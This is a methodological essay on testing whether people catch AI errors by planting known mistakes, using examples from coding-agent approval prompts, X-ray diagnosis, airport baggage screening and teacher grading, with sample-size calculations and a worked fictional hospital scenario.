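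The AI company Anthropic has run a test closer to what an assurance program needs. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experiment changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

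In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests, most of which are probably for safe commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a dangerous one. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the result to support a new default in which an automated check replaces most requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the check would block.

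### Safety, consent and realism

A planted error must never affect a patient. The safest method is a simulation with old X-rays whose diagnoses the hospital already knows. In live work, the software would have to correct each planted output as soon as the doctor responded, and keep the report open until the doctor had looked again. Even then, the first output might influence the doctor, or an emergency might interrupt the correction. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when doing so won't affect the people whose cases are under review or make the staff perform worse.

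Doctors should agree in advance to receive planted errors, without being told which outputs will contain them. An ethics committee should approve any test on live cases, because patients have an interest in it too. The agreement should also cover what happens to individual scores. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. Yet in the last six months of the airport study, 82% of screeners had seen too few planted threats for their individual scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. Most hospitals would have even less data on each doctor, so they should report results for groups.

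People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. In a randomised experiment this affects both groups, so the difference between them is more reliable than either group's acceptance rate. But if the test makes everyone check everything, a harmful feature will look harmless. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. The hospital could plant a few errors throughout the year, so that they become part of ordinary work, and compare the results with natural errors discovered later.

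Planted errors can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. In about one in six images, the planted threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this clue, the share of planted threats screeners missed would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

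Invented AI errors may also be easier to spot than the tool's real ones. The hospital can reduce this difference by reusing errors that the same version of the tool made on past images.

It should also plant errors in both directions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that was marked 5 out of 10 but deserved either 8 or 2, after checking that ChatGPT made similar mistakes. They told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had. When the mark was too low, teachers' corrections were 22% further from the fair mark if they had been told it came from an AI. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too high, so a program that planted only generous marks would have missed the effect.

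### How many wrong outputs are enough?

Let *p*1 and *p*2 be wrong-advice acceptance without and with the feature, and *p* the average of the two. The number of wrong outputs needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2))]² / (*p*2 − *p*1)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 40% to 60%, the part in square brackets is about 1.97. Squaring it gives 3.88, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 97.

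| Rise in wrong-advice acceptance | Wrong outputs per group | Checked cases per group if 2% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 97 | 4,850 |
| 40% to 50% | 387 | 19,350 |

The numbers in the last column are large because someone must check every case to find the few that the system got wrong. Planted errors avoid most of this work. If the hospital replaced 3% of outputs with known errors, each group would see 97 of them in about 3,230 cases. In a simulation where half of the outputs were wrong, 194 cases would be enough, but doctors would soon notice the high error rate and become more suspicious than they are at work.

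The formula treats every decision as independent, which isn't true when the same doctor makes several. Some radiologists in the blood-clot study rejected half of the tool's positive flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Ten decisions by one person therefore provide less information than one decision by each of ten people. If each doctor sees *m* wrong outputs, the required number grows by a factor of

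1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in acceptance that comes from differences between doctors. If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The hospital would then need about 184 wrong outputs per group, or 19 doctors with ten each. Goulas and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each teacher a single planted error.

A study that finds no clear rise may be too small to detect one. With 97 independent wrong outputs in each group, a program has only about a 29% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%.

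### A decision rule, and a fictional year

A program should decide in advance what result would stop it from releasing a feature. For example, it could hold back a feature if wrong-advice acceptance rises but neither system accuracy nor joint accuracy does. It should calculate joint accuracy at the system's real error rate, because a test with planted errors contains more mistakes than ordinary work.

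Suppose a group of hospitals uses the X-ray tool and tests four changes in a year, each on a random half of its doctors. The table gives the figures without and with each change, and we assume they are exact.

| Month | Change | System accuracy | Right-advice acceptance | Wrong-advice acceptance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | New screen with a well-known logo | 90%, 90% | 80%, 81% | 40%, 60% | 78.0%, 76.9% |
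| April | Error rate for each type of machine | 90%, 90% | 80%, 86% | 40%, 30% | 78.0%, 84.4% |
| July | Updated model | 90%, 96% | 86%, 90% | 30%, 42% | 84.4%, 88.7% |
| October | Written explanations | 96%, 96% | 90%, 94% | 42%, 58% | 88.7%, 91.9% |

The rule holds back the January screen, even if doctors say they trust it more. The April labels pass easily because doctors accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones.

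In July, doctors accept a larger share of wrong outputs, but the greater reliance is justified. The new model makes 40 errors per 1,000 X-rays instead of 100, so doctors accept about 17 wrong outputs instead of 30. If they had kept accepting outputs at the old rates, joint accuracy would have been 85.4% instead of 88.7%.

The October explanations also pass, but the hospitals might still reject them. In every 1,000 X-rays, doctors accept about 38 more right outputs and 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong output does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. The rule would have to weight the two kinds of mistake to detect this.

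Real results would also be uncertain. Distinguishing a joint accuracy of 78% from 79% takes about 26,500 cases per group, even if all the decisions are independent. The program therefore has to decide whether to release a feature when its effect on accuracy is unclear. A cautious program would hold back any feature that clearly raises acceptance of wrong advice until it has clear evidence that the feature improves accuracy.

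### Who should measure and publish the results?

In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, and argue that testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness. They describe the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three people. Its operators had time to see that the targets weren't missiles, but they had been trained to trust the system. The army's earlier tests had also left out features of many friendly flights that the system encountered in the war.

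A vendor with a reputation to protect could deliberately choose easy cases. Suppose doctors accept 5% of glaring errors and 60% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted errors are glaring, the doctors will accept 16% of the wrong advice. If only 20% are glaring, the same doctors will accept 49%. EDPS's checklist suggests tracking how often staff override a system, but staff given a target for that rate could raise it by rejecting correct outputs.

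Airport security offers one way to separate the tester from the organisation under test. According to an undated contract document from the UK's Department for Transport, the department used an outside supplier to prepare and approve the libraries of planted threats and to analyse the scores that airports returned each month. An AI regulator could likewise keep a secret stock of errors for each type of system. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library that represents the threats screeners must find, and adjusting scores for the difficulty of each image.

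The hospital would still run the test, since only it has the doctors and the ordinary working conditions. The regulator could publish how it chose the cases, how many were wrong, and how often doctors accepted right outputs and wrong ones. It should include failed and abandoned tests, or organisations will keep testing until they get a good result. EDPS also favours regular outside audits, and cites one of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, a figure that combines right and wrong ones.

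### When the truth is late or disputed

In some tasks, the correct answer becomes known only after weeks, and only for some cases. Of the 35,896 patients who had a first scan with AI in the blood-clot study, 3.8% had another within 30 days. These patients are unlikely to be typical. In cases where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, the radiologist and the tool agreed that 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have removed the clot. A better test would be to have specialists review a random sample of the original scans without seeing what the radiologist or the tool had concluded.

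Specialists may disagree, however. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, uses to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. The researchers tracked how often clinicians left its most serious warnings, marked in red, unresolved. The rate fell from 20% to zero among the clinicians who did this least, but it fell and then partly rose again among those who did it most, which suggests that they were paying little attention to the tool.

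An unresolved warning is a mistake only if the warning was right. When two clinicians rated the same visits for errors, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With so little agreement, the measured acceptance of wrong advice could depend heavily on who did the rating. A program could ask several experts to judge each case independently, then report results separately for the cases where they agreed and the cases where they disagreed. Dropping the disputed cases would make the test easier than the real work.

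### Work that is too long to check

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a task with 50 actions has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch such errors by reviewing the final output, and that thorough testing in advance costs too much for most organisations.

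Human judgment is still the main safeguard for many AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes an experiment where 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

A program can plant one defect at a known point in the agent's work and record whether the overseer finds it before it does damage. The program should vary that point, since Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on. It should include subtle defects as well as obviously dangerous commands. It should also repeat the test as users gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users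 do so more often.

To find natural errors, experts could examine a random sample of actions in full, with extra samples from the riskiest kinds. EDPS gives the example of reviewing 10% of a system's logs. These audits happen too late to prevent the errors they find, but they can show whether planted defects resemble real ones.

The amount of human checking also matters. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that companies report an agent's reliability together with the human effort needed to achieve it, and that companies either measure how often reviewers succeed or state their assumptions. In one comparison, two agents working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.
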